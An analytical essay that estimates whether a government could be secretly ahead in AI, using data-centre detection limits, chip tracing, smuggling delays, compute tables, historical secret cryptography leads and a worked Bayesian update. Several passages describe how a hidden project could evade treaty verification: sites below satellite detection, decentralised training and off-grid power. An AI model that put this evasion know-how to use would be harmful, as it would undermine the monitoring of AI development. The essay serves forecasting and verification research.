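*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a facility must be for inspectors enforcing an AI treaty to miss it. It cites a program that detects data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and none below. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single open study, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies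 may do better. They also think that 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if the owner is deliberately hiding the site.

Sales records limit how many chips a secret government system could be using. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

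These studies estimate what outsiders could find, but not how soon. Chip smuggling to China gives a rough idea of the delay. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a US indictment alleging that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The charges became public long after officials first held shipments to the front company. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, but allows for a range of 10 to 80%. A hidden stock of chips could therefore stay out of public view for a year or longer.

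The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a proposed agreement between the US and China to slow AI development, with each side verifying the other's compliance. The project estimated that a Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the effort later. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, these chips would perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. But even at 1.4%, the rest of the world would have 70 times as much compute, so a secret project could be very large and still be far behind. The AI Futures Project wants its plan adopted, which gives it some reason to think cheating would not be worthwhile.

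People could also expose a secret system. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists the objection that leaks become more likely as a development becomes more important and more people know about it. Building a frontier model takes a large team of specialists, and their former colleagues would notice if many of them left for government work at the same time.

### How little a specialised system needs

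All these traces shrink with the size of the training run. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, roughly 40% of its peak speed in a common number format. The number of chips a run needs is therefore:

chips = training compute / (4 × 10^14 × seconds of training)

The table applies this to four runs. It uses the figure of 130 MW for 100,000 H100s from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and Epoch's estimate that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt. Newer chips would need less power.

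| Training run | H100s | Time | Power | Cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the largest biology models | 1,000 | 29 days | 1.3 MW | $50 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 29 days | 13 MW | $500 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, near the largest known run in July 2025 | 100,000 | 145 days | 130 MW | $5 billion |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a guess at the frontier in late 2026 | 1 million | 145 days | 1.3 GW | $50 billion |

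The last row assumes that the largest runs have kept growing four- to fivefold a year. A secret general model would need about that much compute to match the frontier, unless it used better methods. Reaching that level would take all of the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for, gathered in one project. This would be even harder for China than for the US. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. A million chips would have been half of that compute, and Chinese companies would have noticed the shortage.

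A government would not have to build anything for the smallest run in the table, because Venado, at Los Alamos, could complete it in about 15 days. The public knows that Venado exists but not what most of its users compute. GenCast needed less than a hundredth as much compute as that run, so a specialised system as good as the best public weather model could be trained on a few dozen chips in an ordinary office building.

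Governments also have data that companies cannot buy, such as sonar recordings, intercepted communications and measurements from nuclear tests. If data limits specialised systems more than compute does, as Epoch believes it does in biology, an agency could lead in the fields where it holds the only good data. Some of these fields may have no public system for comparison. Few such leads would affect AI timelines, though a reliable way to locate a rival's submarines might.

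### The strongest case for a hidden lead

A government that wanted the best general model could take a company's model, as Los Alamos did with o3, and train it further on classified data. It could rent chips in data centres whose users are secret, or spread the work over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that such decentralised training is increasingly successful and makes hidden projects harder to find. A site with 100,000 H100s could run on reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, without drawing on the grid, and would cost $5 billion, only about 5% of one year's US intelligence budget.

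The US government has kept a much larger project secret before. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, yet most Americans learned of it only when the first atomic bomb fell on Japan.

Algorithms are the most important part of the case. If a small secret team found a much more efficient way to train models, it could match the frontier with far less compute, and so with fewer chips, less power and less money. Koopmanschap and Barten expect ordinary algorithmic progress to make treaties harder to enforce for the same reason.

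Everything in this case is possible, but most of it would lead only to a somewhat better version of a company's model, or to a model about the size of those at the 2025 frontier. To be clearly ahead, the government would need a better algorithm. Companies are looking for the same kind of improvement with many more researchers and far more chips for experiments, so they would probably find it before long too. Secrecy was also easier for the Manhattan Project, which had wartime censorship and no commercial satellites overhead. Even so, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, and the project's leaders cared more about avoiding oversight at home than about stopping espionage. A rival's intelligence service might likewise learn of a modern secret project before the country's own legislature did.

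### Two secret leads and a silence

Governments have secretly held long leads in cryptography. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially the same method, now known as RSA, and published it in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its own discovery until 1997.

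The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept an even longer lead. Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of slightly different messages and studying how the difference changes during encryption. IBM's designers knew of the technique by 1974, when they were working on what became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES), and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, which also knew of it. Eli Biham and Shamir published the technique around 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, which suggested that its designers had known of the attack.

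A few mathematicians could develop both secret ideas on paper, in a field that was central to the agencies' work and had few outside researchers. Specialised AI for sonar or code-breaking resembles that situation much more than frontier language models do. A hidden algorithm would resemble it too, except that thousands of people outside government now do AI research. These examples cannot show how common secret leads are, because the public knows only about those that someone later disclosed.

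In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and that the leading scientists in the field had gone quiet. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. His reasoning was good, but people remember it partly because he was right, and others may have inferred secret projects from similar silences when there were none.

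### A worked update

Bayes' rule shows how much the missing traces should change a forecaster's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose that a forecaster starts with a 5% probability that some government has a general model at least a year ahead of every company's. One piece of evidence is that there is no confirmed public report of a huge secret training project. The forecaster might expect this 10% of the time if the model exists and 95% of the time if it doesn't. The other is that the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models with those of other companies instead of one of its own. That might have a 40% chance if the secret model exists and 80% otherwise. Starting odds of 0.053 become:

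0.053 × (0.10 / 0.95) × (0.40 / 0.80) = 0.0028, or about 0.3%

These numbers are illustrative. Someone persuaded by the strongest case might raise the 10% to 50%, which would make the answer about 1.4%. The multiplication also treats the two pieces of evidence as independent, although a government that hid its data centres well would probably restrict who could use the model too.

| Claim about some government | Before | After |
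|---|---|---|
| It has a general model a year ahead of every company's | 5% | 0.3% |
| It has a specialised system better than any public one in its field | 50% | 50% |
| It has a specialised system with a timeline-relevant capability | 2% | 2% |

The last two rows do not change because a system trained on 1,000 chips would leave no visible trace and would not replace a chatbot, so the evidence is equally likely whether or not such a system exists. With these starting probabilities, a hidden specialised system that matters to timelines is about seven times as likely as a hidden general lead. But the 2% is the forecaster's initial guess, and tracking data centres will not improve it.

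### What should change the estimate

Unexplained demand for power would be the clearest sign of a large general project. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws almost the same amount of power day and night. Bitcoin mines and some factories do too, and companies also build sites without announcing them. Suppose researchers found an unexplained 100 MW site, and that this discovery was ten times as likely if the secret general model existed as if it did not. The 0.3% estimate would rise only to about 3%. If investigators then ruled out a mine and a private owner, the estimate should rise much further.

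Unexplained chip purchases are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with smuggling, and its earlier research found vendors who sold chips a few hundred at a time. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks if used together, but not if scattered among many buyers. Evidence that one state-linked buyer had gathered 100,000 of them would be much more worrying than a larger smuggled total.

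A sudden silence in publications, which Flerov noticed in physics in 1942, is a weaker signal for AI today because companies already keep much of their research private. It would still be informative in a field where university researchers normally publish, especially if several of them had moved to the same government laboratory. It is also one of the few signs that could reveal a specialised project, since it does not depend on how many chips the project uses. Another such sign would be an agency assembling an archive like ERA5 in a field with no public equivalent.
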